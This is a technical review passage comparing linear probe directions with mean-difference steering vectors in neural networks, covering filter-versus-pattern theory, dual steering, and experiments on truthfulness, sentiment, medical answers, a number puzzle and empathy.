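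Suppose one electrode picks up a brain signal s plus the heartbeat d, so x₁ = s + d, while another picks up only the heartbeat, so x₂ = d. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern, which is how strongly the signal appears at each electrode, is (1, 0). Anyone who read the filter's weights as the pattern would wrongly conclude that both electrodes pick up the signal equally strongly. In another example, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel with no information about the classes as to the informative one.

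The pattern a belongs to a forward model, x = as + ε, which describes the data x as the signal s times the pattern, plus noise ε. The filter w belongs to a backward model, ŝ = w·x, which estimates the signal from the data. A surgeon trying to avoid damaging a brain function needs the pattern, because it shows where the function's signal appears. A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs only an accurate estimate of the patient's mental state, so it can use the filter.

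Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets with 64 channels arranged in a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained logistic classifiers to detect the signal and correlated several estimates with the signal's true pattern.

| Estimate | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
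| Classifier weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Classifier weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Classifier weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Patterns computed from the classifiers | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All the classifiers gave large weights to the upper right corner, where only the distractor appears, because they use those channels to cancel it elsewhere. An L1 penalty sets many weights to zero, but a filter with few non-zero weights can still extract a signal that appears in many channels. The L2 penalty helped most, which fits its tendency to pull a logistic probe towards the mean difference. Correlation did worse than covariance because it divides by each channel's standard deviation, which shrinks the values where the distractor is strong.

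### From the filter back to the pattern

Haufe and colleagues proved that, for a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to Cw, where C is the covariance of all the data regardless of label. Each entry of Cw is the covariance of one channel with the filter's score. Up to scale, Cw is also the vector that best reconstructs the data when multiplied by the score.

Applied to the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹Δμ, the formula gives back the mean difference. If a share π of the examples has the concept, the total covariance is the within-class covariance plus a term for the gap between the class averages:

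C = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ.

Multiplying by the discriminant gives

CΣ⁻¹Δμ = Δμ + π(1 − π)Δμ(ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) = [1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ]Δμ.

The expression in square brackets is a positive number, so the result points along Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker use this identity to explain why the directions at the two ends of their family can suit different purposes.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the concept raises the first coordinate by 2, a shared disturbance affects both coordinates, and the discriminant is (5, −4). Multiplying it by the within-class covariance gives

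Σ(5, −4) = (5·5 − 4·4, 4·5 − 5·4) = (9, 0).

With classes of equal size, the total covariance gives (14, 0), which has the same direction. The weight of −4 disappears because it only cancelled the disturbance.

The formula recovers the concept's pattern only if the filter extracts the concept well. If the mean difference (1, 0) is the filter, its pattern is C(1, 0) = (6, 4). The filter's score contains the shared disturbance, so the second coordinate varies with the score. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking how accurately a filter predicts the label before interpreting its pattern.

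With few training examples, a probe may give every example in a class the same score. The score is then the label on another scale, and the pattern computed from the training data is exactly the mean difference. An ordinary logistic probe's scores vary within each class, so its pattern can differ from the mean difference.

Converting a filter into a pattern removes weights that only cancel noise, but it does not remove correlates of the concept, such as the pasture in the earlier horse example. Haufe and colleagues describe the same limitation for brain processes that occur together.

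### Pattern-based concept vectors

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied this idea to concept activation vectors (CAVs) in image networks. Instead of predicting the label from the activation, they predict each coordinate of the activation from the label y. The slopes of these regressions form the pattern-based CAV:

v = Cov(h, y)/Var(y).

For labels of 0 and 1, this equals the mean difference. The average label is π and the average activation is πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀. The average of the product hy is πμ₁, since examples without the concept contribute nothing. Hence

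Cov(h, y) = πμ₁ − π[πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀] = π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The variance of the label is π(1 − π), so the quotient is μ₁ − μ₀ = Δμ. Using labels of −1 and +1 halves the vector without changing its direction. This is why pattern-based CAVs and the mean difference had identical results in the benchmark by Zaigrajew and colleagues. Unlike the mean difference, the regression form also works with graded labels and with a penalty that favours sparse patterns.

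Pahde and colleagues used artificial concepts to measure how well CAVs match a known direction. They added timestamps to some photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and generated images of synthetic birds with interchangeable parts. For each image, the true direction was the difference between the activations with and without the concept. They compared linear SVM directions with pattern-based CAVs at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard image network. The pattern-based CAVs had higher cosine similarity with the true directions at every layer, but the SVM directions separated the examples better.

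The test suits the mean difference, because the average of these true directions is also a mean difference. But the test is reasonable if the goal is to learn how an activation moves when an image gains the concept.

Pahde and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to stop relying on an unwanted concept, by penalising how much the output changes when activations move along the concept's CAV. With a timestamp on every test image, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.73 with the pattern-based CAV and to 0.59 with the SVM direction. On clean images, accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.76 with the pattern-based CAV and to 0.82 with the SVM direction. The pattern-based CAV was more effective against the timestamp but probably also suppressed useful features that correlate with the timestamp. They suggest that classifier weights may be better for detecting whether a concept is present.

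### What the later layers read

The effect of a push depends on how the rest of the network uses the activation. Suppose the output is r·h plus a constant, where h is the activation and r is a vector that describes how the later layers use it. Adding v to h then changes the output by r·v. In a real network, this holds approximately for small steps, with r as the gradient of the output with respect to h.

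In the two-dimensional example, the unit-length probe direction is (0.78, −0.62) and the mean difference is (1, 0). The table shows how far a step of length one moves the output for five values of r.

| Later layers' vector r | Step along the probe direction | Step along the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.78 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.16 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | −0.47 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −0.62 | 0 |
| (0.78, −0.62) | 1 | 0.78 |

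If the later layers read only the first coordinate, pushing along the probe's direction loses about a fifth of the effect. If they add the two coordinates, the probe's negative weight on the second cancels most of the effect, and if they give the second a larger weight, the effect reverses. The probe's AUROC is 0.854 in every row because detection does not depend on r.

For r = (0, 1), the output doesn't depend on the only coordinate that the concept affects, yet pushing along the probe direction still changes the output. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network's output depends on the concept. Pahde and colleagues built a similar case with a linear classifier that was insensitive to the concept. Its apparent sensitivity to the SVM direction changed with the angle of the noise, while its sensitivity to the pattern-based CAV was always zero.

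In the last row, the later layers weight the coordinates exactly as the probe does, and the probe direction moves the output further than the mean difference does. Such a network is plausible, because a network whose own task requires it to detect the concept has to handle the same shared disturbance, and training may give it weights that cancel it. In this example, the probe direction moves the output more than the mean difference whenever the later layers subtract the second coordinate with a weight more than about 0.35 times that of the first.

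The pattern argument therefore does not by itself establish which direction steers better. For a step of fixed length, pushing along r always has the largest effect, and neither the probe direction nor the mean difference is calculated from r. Haufe and colleagues make a related point about optogenetics, in which experimenters control brain activity with light and study the effect on behaviour. Interpreting such an experiment requires a model of how behaviour depends on brain activity, which the pattern a stimulus leaves in the recordings does not provide. Steering is similar, because the experimenter sets the activation and observes the output.

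When the later layers are linear, the mean difference does have one advantage for any r. Adding the full vector Δμ changes the output by r·Δμ, which is exactly how much the average output differs between examples with and without the concept, including any part of the difference that comes from correlates. Pushing along the probe direction may exaggerate that difference, shrink it or reverse it.

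### Scores and displacements

A probe direction and a steering direction are not interchangeable, although both are lists of numbers of the same length. A probe direction is used to compute a score from an activation, while a steering direction is a displacement from one activation to another. As a result, a change of coordinates can change the two lists of numbers in different ways.

Suppose we describe activations in new coordinates, h′ = Mh, where M is an invertible matrix, and adjust the later layers so that the network's outputs stay the same. A displacement v becomes Mv. A probe direction w has to become (M⁻¹)ᵀw to keep its scores unchanged. The two rules are the same if M is a rotation, but differ for most other changes of coordinates.

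For instance, multiplying the first coordinate by 10 turns the mean difference (2, 0) into (20, 0) and the probe's discriminant direction (5, −4) into (0.5, −4). The probe's scores and AUROC do not change, but the angle between the two directions grows from 39 to 83 degrees. Adding the new probe direction to the activation pushes it along (0.05, −4) in the original coordinates, instead of (5, −4). The push along the probe direction therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, while adding the mean difference gives the same push at either scale.

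Pahde and colleagues proved that the weights of unpenalised logistic regression behave this way. In a toy experiment, multiplying the signal coordinate by 1,000 made the filter direction diverge from the concept. Scaling the features before training reduces this problem, but the pattern-based CAV still matched the true direction better in their image networks.

Sadeghi and Becker apply the same distinction when they transfer directions between language models. They fit linear maps between the source and target models' activations on neutral text. They transfer a steering direction with the source-to-target map, but use the transpose of the target-to-source map for a probe direction, because the transferred probe has to score the target's activations as if they came from the source.

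To convert a probe direction into a displacement, we need a rule for measuring the size of a push. Suppose that the size of v is vᵀBv for some matrix B, and we want the smallest push that raises the probe's score by a fixed amount. The solution is

v ∝ B⁻¹w.

If B is the identity matrix, size is ordinary length and the best push is along the probe direction. If B = Σ⁻¹, size is relative to how much activations vary along each axis, so a movement of a given length counts as larger where they vary less. The best push is then along Σw, which for the discriminant is the mean difference.

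The choice of B can change which direction seems better for steering. In the last row of the table, where r points along the probe direction, the probe direction has a larger effect than the mean difference when both steps have length one. But when the steps are equally large relative to natural variation, the mean difference moves the output about 4 per cent further. A fair comparison of steering directions therefore has to state how step size is measured.

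### The causal inner product

In 2024, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed another way to convert scores into displacements, based on a language model's vocabulary. In the last layer, the model computes the logit of a token y as h·γ_y, where γ_y is a fixed vector for that token. The difference between two such vectors is therefore a probe direction. For example, u = γ_queen − γ_king gives the score u·h, which is the logit of "queen" minus the logit of "king".

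Adding u to the activation raises this score but may also change unrelated ones, such as the difference between "King" and "king". To avoid this, they defined the causal inner product, an alternative to the dot product. Under it, the directions of two concepts are perpendicular if the concepts can vary independently, as gender and capitalisation can. They estimated it as

⟨u, z⟩ = uᵀG⁻¹z,

where G is the covariance of the token vectors over the whole vocabulary. The corresponding displacement is v = G⁻¹u. Adding it changes another logit difference z·h by z·v = zᵀG⁻¹u, which is the causal inner product of z and u. If gender and capitalisation are perpendicular under this product, the gap between "King" and "king" does not change.

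*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constant logit difference does not guarantee constant probabilities. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, divides by a total over all tokens, so a token's probability can fall just because the logits of other tokens have risen.

### Dual steering

Park and colleagues measure the size of a push by how much it changes the model's output probabilities. Their method, dual steering, uses the average token vector that the model predicts:

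φ(h) = Σ_y P(y | h)γ_y.

Each activation h determines one such average, φ(h). Ordinary steering adds the probe direction w to h, which Park and colleagues call a "basic type mismatch". Dual steering instead adds a multiple of w to φ(h), then finds an activation that produces the new average.

Among all activations with a given probe score, dual steering provably finds the one whose output probabilities differ least from the original, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Under further assumptions about the probe and the concept, this activation also least changes the part of the output unrelated to the concept.

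A made-up vocabulary of three tokens shows how the methods differ. Let "father" have the vector (0, 0), "mother" (1, 0) and "friend" (1, 1), and start at h = (0, 0), where all three are equally likely. The logit of "mother" minus that of "father" is the first coordinate of h, so the probe w = (1, 0) always identifies which of the two is more likely. Each method in the table raises this probe's score from 0 to 2.

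| Method | New activation | P("father") | P("mother") | P("friend") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Add the probe direction | (2, 0) | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Causal inner product | (2, −1) | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Dual steering | (2, −0.57) | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

All three methods make "mother" about 7.4 times as likely as "father". Adding the probe direction raises the logit of "friend" as much as that of "mother", because both words' vectors have a first coordinate of 1. The causal inner product keeps the logit of "friend" equal to the average of the other two logits, but the probability of "friend" still falls. Dual steering moves probability only from "father" to "mother".

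In practice, dual steering takes many small steps. Each step solves

G(h)Δh = εw,

where ε is a small number and G(h) is the covariance of the token vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. This is the solution B⁻¹w again, with B = G(h). The causal inner product has the same form but gives every token equal weight and uses one matrix throughout.

The equation may have no solution when the model is nearly certain of its next token. For example, if only "father" and "uncle" are likely, the covariance contains no variation along the direction from "father" to "mother". Park and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the diagonal of G(h). A very large constant would give ordinary steering along w.

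### Tests and assumptions of dual steering

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on the last layer of the language model Gemma-3-4B and of MetaCLIP-2, which matches images with text. In the language model, they used word pairs to define concepts, such as "maintain" and "maintains" for changing a verb to third person. One test text ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding the concept's direction made the unrelated token "to" much more likely partway through the steering, while dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Across the concepts they tested, dual steering generally preserved the unrelated part of the output better at the same probability of the target concept.

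The directions in these tests were mean differences, computed from either the activations h or the averages φ(h). The experiment therefore compares ways of applying a direction, not trained probes with the mean difference. One result is still relevant to that comparison. Ordinary steering often preserved the unrelated probabilities fairly well when the direction was the mean difference of activations, which is already a displacement. Even then, the ranking of unrelated tokens could shift considerably, and dual steering was more reliable.

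The guarantee about unrelated outputs depends on two assumptions. One is that the probe gives the correct probability of the concept for every possible activation, which Park and colleagues call a "stringent requirement". A probe is trained on a limited set of examples, and its probabilities may not stay correct as steering moves the activation away from those examples. When the assumption failed in Park and colleagues' tests, dual steering still preserved unrelated outputs better than ordinary steering.

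The other assumption is that the concept affects all its token pairs equally. If "mother" is three times as likely as "father", then "aunt" must also be three times as likely as "uncle". A sentence that has already given the sex of one relative but not of another could break this rule, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not always hold.

Their formulas also apply only where the activation directly determines the probabilities through a softmax. Researchers usually steer in earlier layers, where a push passes through attention and other nonlinear steps before it affects the output. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of those layers to future work.

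## What happens when probe directions are used to steer

Only experiments can show whether the probe direction or the mean difference steers better, and these experiments are easy to get wrong. A vector can look effective because it disturbs the model more than the other vector does, or because almost any vector would have had the same effect.

### What a fair test needs

Scaling every vector to length one does not make a comparison fair, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker therefore hold the side effect equal instead. They measure it on sentences that have nothing to do with the concept, as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering:

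K = (1/|N|) Σₓ KL(p₀(· | x) ‖ p_T(· | x)),

where N is the set of neutral sentences, p₀ is the model's prediction after sentence x without steering, and p_T is its prediction with steering. K is zero if steering changes nothing on neutral text.

Suppose that, at the same length, direction A moves the output towards the concept by 0.3 with K = 0.001, while direction B moves it by 0.4 with K = 0.004. For small pushes, the effect grows roughly in proportion to the strength, and K in proportion to the square of the strength. Halving B's strength therefore reduces its K to about 0.001 and its effect to about 0.2, so A has the larger effect for the same side effect. A low K doesn't guarantee that the push leaves the task undisturbed, because K is measured only on neutral text.

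Steering along random directions shows how much effect any push would have, but the size of those pushes needs to be controlled too. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, a study of empathy, Jisun (2026) scaled each vector by how widely activations spread along it. Activations spread less along the random directions than along the empathy directions, so the random pushes were smaller. Jisun therefore added a comparison with 12 random vectors of equal length at the same layer. Twelve is still a small number, because a direction no better than random would beat all 12 about once in 13 tries.

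Reversing the sign of a direction that controls a concept should also change its effect. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested this for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, using the mean difference between 20 harmless and 20 harmful prompts. Without steering, the model refused 4 of 50 borderline prompts. Steering towards refusal raised this to as many as 9, while steering towards compliance left it between 3 and 5. The low baseline left little room for a decrease, but if both signs had raised refusals, the vector would have been disturbing the model rather than controlling refusal.

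Researchers should choose the steering strength on separate prompts from those used for the reported results, as in *AxBench*. Sadeghi and Becker extend this rule to the choice of direction. They pick the best λ on one set of held-out examples and measure the resulting direction's effect on another. They count that direction as better than the mean difference only if its effect is at least 10 per cent larger and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap excludes zero.

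### From two directions to a whole family

Two early papers on truthfulness, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark), compared steering language models with a trained probe's direction and with the mean difference. Both found that the mean difference could steer better. *AxBench* later found the same for hundreds of concepts.

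These studies compared two fixed directions, each at a chosen strength. They could not show whether a direction between them would have worked better than either, or how much of the mean difference's advantage would remain if both had equal side effects.

Sadeghi and Becker addressed both questions with their family of directions w_λ, which approaches the mean difference as λ grows. They computed every direction from a formula, so none is the weight vector of a trained classifier. They tested the mean difference itself and 13 values of λ, from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, where τ is again the average within-class variance per dimension.

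The experiments used three instruction-tuned models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer just before the midpoint. The truthfulness examples were true and false answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. The sentiment examples were 2,000 Yelp reviews. Half of each data set was used to compute the directions and the other half to test them.

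To steer, they added a vector proportional to the length of the current activation, from the last token of the prompt onwards. They measured two effects:

- For truthfulness, the effect is the change in the answer margin, which is the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one.
- For sentiment, the prompt was the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was". The effect is the change in the log odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones, such as "terrible".

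Each direction was tested at six strengths, and interpolating between them gave its effect at a common value of K. That value was the K that the mean-difference direction produced at one fixed strength. It was very small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

### Where detection and steering peak

Detection was best near λ = τ for both concepts in all three models, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98. The mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was strongest at much larger λ, between 10τ and 316τ. The table gives the steering effect of three directions as a multiple of the mean difference's effect at the same K.

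| Concept and model | Highest AUROC | Steering at λ = τ | Steering at 10τ | Steering at 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.981 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

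The direction that best detects truthfulness steers weakly, with 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's effect. No direction in the family met the threshold for steering clearly better than the mean difference, which was a 10 per cent gain. The largest gain was 9.6 per cent, in Qwen.

For sentiment, by contrast, the best detector (at 3τ in LLaMA and Qwen, and at τ in Gemma) steered about as well as the mean difference, with 0.99 to 1.11 times its effect. Directions between the two steered better than either. When Sadeghi and Becker chose λ on one set of reviews and tested it on the other, the chosen direction had a 27 to 56 per cent larger effect than the mean difference.

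Steering with the mean difference raised the truthfulness margin by 0.33 nats in LLaMA, 0.60 in Qwen and 0.56 in Gemma. A rise of 0.33 nats multiplies the probability of the true answer relative to the strongest false one by about 1.4, and a rise of 0.60 multiplies it by about 1.8. Neither rise necessarily changes which answer the model gives.

Gemma has the widest gap between detection and steering. Its mean-difference directions barely detect truthfulness (AUROC 0.596) or sentiment (AUROC 0.631), yet they steer both. Screening steering directions by AUROC would have excluded them.

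Much of the pattern can be explained by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects the output. The effect of w_λ relative to that of the mean difference is then the cosine similarity between the two vectors, multiplied by how much harder the budget allows a push along w_λ to be. At λ = τ, the cosine is only 0.25 to 0.46, and the push can be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, which is too little to compensate. This assumption correctly predicts where steering peaks in all six cases. It underestimates the gains for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, so the part of the vector perpendicular to the mean difference must also have contributed there.

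Changing the budget K makes little difference to the separation. Sadeghi and Becker recalculated the effects at budgets from a quarter to four times the original, and the best steering direction was at λ = 3τ or higher in every case. For truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, the effect of the direction at λ = τ stayed at 13 to 27 per cent of the mean difference's effect.

### Detection without steering in the upper layers

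Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, with a coarser set of six directions. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the range of best steering directions was closer to the mean difference than the range of best detectors was. The two ranges overlapped in a few of these cases. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer at all.

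The sweep also shows why a layer with a good detector may be a poor place to steer. The table compares three of LLaMA's 32 layers. The AUROC is for the best detector in the family, and the steering effects are for the mean difference.

| Layer | Truthfulness, AUROC | Truthfulness, steering effect | Sentiment, AUROC | Sentiment, steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
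| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

At layer 28, a probe can still read truthfulness easily, but steering with the mean difference no longer changes the answers. A small steering budget cannot explain this, because each layer had its own budget and layer 28's was the largest for truthfulness. The effect of steering on truthfulness also fell almost to zero in Gemma's upper layers, while sentiment remained steerable in the upper layers of all three models. The two steering tasks differ, though, because truthfulness is measured over a whole answer and sentiment only on the next word.

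Even for truthfulness, the mean difference is not always the best steering direction. At layer 20 of Qwen, the intermediate direction at 10τ raised the margin by 0.302, compared with 0.125 for the mean difference. At other layers, including those Sadeghi and Becker had chosen in advance, intermediate directions had no clear advantage. The evidence that the best directions for detection and steering differ is therefore much stronger than the evidence for exactly which direction steers best.

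They also replaced addition with a method that rotates the activation towards the direction without changing the activation's length. In the four cases where rotation reached the budget, steering again peaked closer to the mean difference than detection did. The method rotated some activations more than others, and near the intermediate directions it often acted more strongly on the task's texts than on the neutral ones. This gave those directions an advantage that the budget did not remove, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they steer better than the mean difference.

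### When the probe reads the text it steers

In their main experiment, Sadeghi and Becker derived the directions from different texts than the prompts they used for steering. The sentiment directions came from the first 120 words of a review, but the steering prompts had only 24 words and a closing phrase. The truthfulness prompts included an instruction that the labelled examples lacked. A direction might steer badly simply because it came from a different kind of text.

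They therefore repeated the experiment with matching texts. For sentiment, they computed the directions from the steering prompts, at the token where steering begins. For truthfulness, they used the same question-and-answer format to compute the directions and to steer, and dropped the instruction. The table compares the two experiments, with effects given as multiples of the mean difference's effect. The first pair of columns is for λ = τ, and the second is for the λ chosen on separate examples.

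| Concept and model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Chosen λ, original texts | Chosen λ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

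With matched texts, the results for sentiment look much more like those for truthfulness. The effect of the direction at λ = τ falls to between 22 and 54 per cent of the mean difference's effect, and intermediate directions no longer have an advantage in LLaMA and Gemma. The sentiment probe's success at steering in the first experiment evidently depended on reading the longer reviews.

One caveat to the 22 per cent figure for LLaMA is that, with matched texts, λ = τ no longer gives the best sentiment detector. The best one is at λ = 32τ, much closer to the mean difference. Steering still peaks at a larger λ, between 100τ and 316τ.

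For truthfulness in Gemma, by contrast, the direction at λ = τ steers 1.30 times as strongly as the mean difference. Both effects fell without the instruction, but the mean difference's effect fell more, from 0.56 to 0.19 nats, while the effect at λ = τ fell from about 0.36 to 0.25. The ratio between two directions can therefore rise even when neither steers better.

Steering peaked closer to the mean difference than detection did in all six matched cases, including this one. This is the study's most reliable finding, although it comes from only two concepts. Besides changing the match between texts, the control took the sentiment directions from much shorter passages, which lowered AUROC slightly.

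### Carrying directions into another model

If two models represent a concept in similar ways, a direction found in one should work in the other. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with the linear maps between models described earlier, which were fitted without the examples of truthfulness or sentiment. Three models give six ordered pairs, so there were twelve cases across the two concepts.

In the twelve cases, transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the AUROC above 0.5 that the target model's own probe achieved. For instance, if the target's own probe scores 0.96 and the transferred one scores 0.89, the transferred probe keeps about 85 per cent. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect of the target's own mean differences, and in 11 of the 12 cases this was a smaller share than the probe kept.

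AUROC exaggerates this contrast because it flattens out near 1. When Sadeghi and Becker converted the scores to a measure of distance between the classes, the probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of that distance and did better than steering in 9 of the 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive under the categories they had fixed in advance. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the lost steering effect. These results therefore do not yet show that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed.

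The experiment supported the distinction between scores and displacements much more clearly. When Gemma's truthfulness mean difference was transferred by the rule for probes instead of the rule for steering directions, its effects in LLaMA and Qwen were −0.13 and −0.03 times those of the models' own mean differences. With the rule for steering directions, they were 0.62 and 0.69 times. Probes also failed when transferred by the wrong rule, the one for steering directions. In the four cases where Gemma was the target, they kept at most 17 per cent of their advantage over chance.

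### Medical errors that steering did not correct

Liu tried to correct a language model's wrong answers to medical exam questions by steering with both mean differences and the weights of trained logistic probes.

Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 10,178 training questions ten times, reasoning step by step. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if at least six of the ten answers to the same question were correct. The model could evidently answer these questions correctly, so suitable steering might have corrected the error. Other wrong answers were based on false medical facts or faulty logic.

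A linear probe on the activation at the last token of each finished answer distinguished overthinking from the other errors with 71.6 per cent accuracy. Always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7 per cent. A second probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 81.5 per cent accuracy.

Liu then steered the model on 1,273 test questions (1,175 for some of the logistic probes). Without steering, the model answered about two thirds of the questions correctly. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, and an asterisk marks changes with p below 0.05.

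| Direction added | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1.0 | Strength 1.5 | Strength 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference for each type of error | | | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Mean difference shared by all types | | | −12.1* | |
| Logistic probe for each type of error | −1.7 | −1.4 | −1.2 | |
| One logistic probe for all questions | −0.4 | −1.0 | −3.0* | |
| Probe for overthinking against correct answers | | | +1.5 | −3.8* |

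The only changes larger than chance would explain were harmful. Steering at several layers at once did not help, and using vectors taken from the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer, did not help either. Liu tried 29 configurations in all on this model and nine on Qwen2.5-7B, and none reliably improved accuracy.

The steering was strong enough to change answers. Steering with the mean difference for each type of error, at strength 1.5, corrected 32 per cent of the model's wrong answers and made 17.4 per cent of its correct answers wrong. Because the model had nearly twice as many correct answers as wrong ones, the gains and losses cancelled out. Some of these answers would probably have changed without steering, since Liu sampled them with a little randomness.

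A single test could easily have missed a small improvement. For example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first entry in the table runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. The evidence against steering is that many attempts produced no consistent gain, although these attempts are not independent because they share questions and use related vectors.

Liu also reports that the probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002, p = 0.97). If this is right, steering only on questions where the probe is most confident would not make the method work. But Liu does not explain how the correlation was calculated, and the effect measured on a single question is noisy, which would pull the correlation towards zero even if the two were related.

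Neither kind of vector did well, so this study does not show that the mean difference is better than a probe. The logistic probes for the three types of error pointed in much more distinct directions than the mean differences; the average cosine similarity between types was 0.23 to 0.54 for the probes and 0.82 for the mean differences. This made no difference to correction or to detection, where both methods told the three types apart with about 51 per cent accuracy.

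The errors were correctable, since taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. A small nonlinear network, trained on the same labels to adjust the activations, raised it by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong. A probe for correctness was also useful without steering. When Liu discarded the 40 per cent of answers with the lowest probe scores, accuracy on the rest was 72.3 per cent, a gain of 5.5 points.

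### Correct reasoning in a number puzzle

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning in a transformer with 3 million parameters, small enough to search thoroughly. They trained it to play a version of Countdown, in which players combine six numbers to reach a target. Given the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, for instance, the model might multiply 6 by 75, go back, and then find 10 × 50 − 75.

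The game provides two exact labels at every step. The first records whether the model can still reach the target from the current numbers without going back, and the second records whether its final answer is correct. The researchers used more than 115,000 of the model's solutions and set aside about 16,000 to test the probes.

From early in the solution, the probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The high scores near the end are less impressive because the model has written out most of its search by then.

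Nwadike and colleagues compared three kinds of steering direction: the weights of the trained linear probes, mean differences, and vectors optimised directly to make a correct final answer more likely. They took these from individual attention heads, the residual stream and other components, and scaled them all to length one. None of the three consistently improved the model's reasoning.

Training a direction for its effect on the output helped in *AxBench* and in the sentiment experiments by Tigges and colleagues, but the optimised vectors failed here. Replacing the probe direction with a better one may therefore not be enough. A single fixed vector may be unsuited to correcting a search whose next step depends on the current numbers. These results come from a small model trained on one game, so they are only weak evidence about large language models.

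### Empathy, and what a score can measure

Jisun steered Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b and Qwen2.5-7B towards more empathetic replies. Each direction was the mean difference between 100 replies that human annotators had rated high on one of two aspects of empathy and 100 they had rated low. The affective aspect is responding with warmth or concern, and the cognitive aspect is showing understanding of what the other person is going through.

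Both aspects were easy to detect. On held-out examples, the two groups' average scores differed by 1.33 to 2.32 standard deviations, which would give an AUROC of about 0.83 to 0.95 if the scores were normally distributed.

The models then replied to 50 prompts, most of them from people seeking emotional support, and a separately trained text classifier rated the replies from 0 to 2. The table shows how much the affective rating rose at the highest steering strength. The last column gives this rise as a share of the natural gap between the model's replies to emotional and neutral prompts.

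| Model | Rise in affective rating | Share of the natural gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 26 per cent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 8 per cent |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.05 | 4 per cent |

The effect in Qwen passes most checks for a fair test. The rating rose step by step from the strongest negative steering to the strongest positive, and it rose more than with any of the 12 random vectors, whose average rise was 0.016. Adding the cognitive direction did not raise the affective rating, so the result is not just a general effect of steering towards better replies. The result in Llama is less secure because it appeared at one layer but not at another, which Jisun had selected by a stricter method that controlled for the wording of the examples.

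It is unknown whether readers would notice the difference. GPT-4o's ratings also indicated that Qwen's replies had become warmer, but a second language model's ratings did not. Jisun also asked six volunteers to compare pairs of replies, but they chose the intended reply in the calibration pairs only 23 times out of 42, so their judgments were inconclusive.

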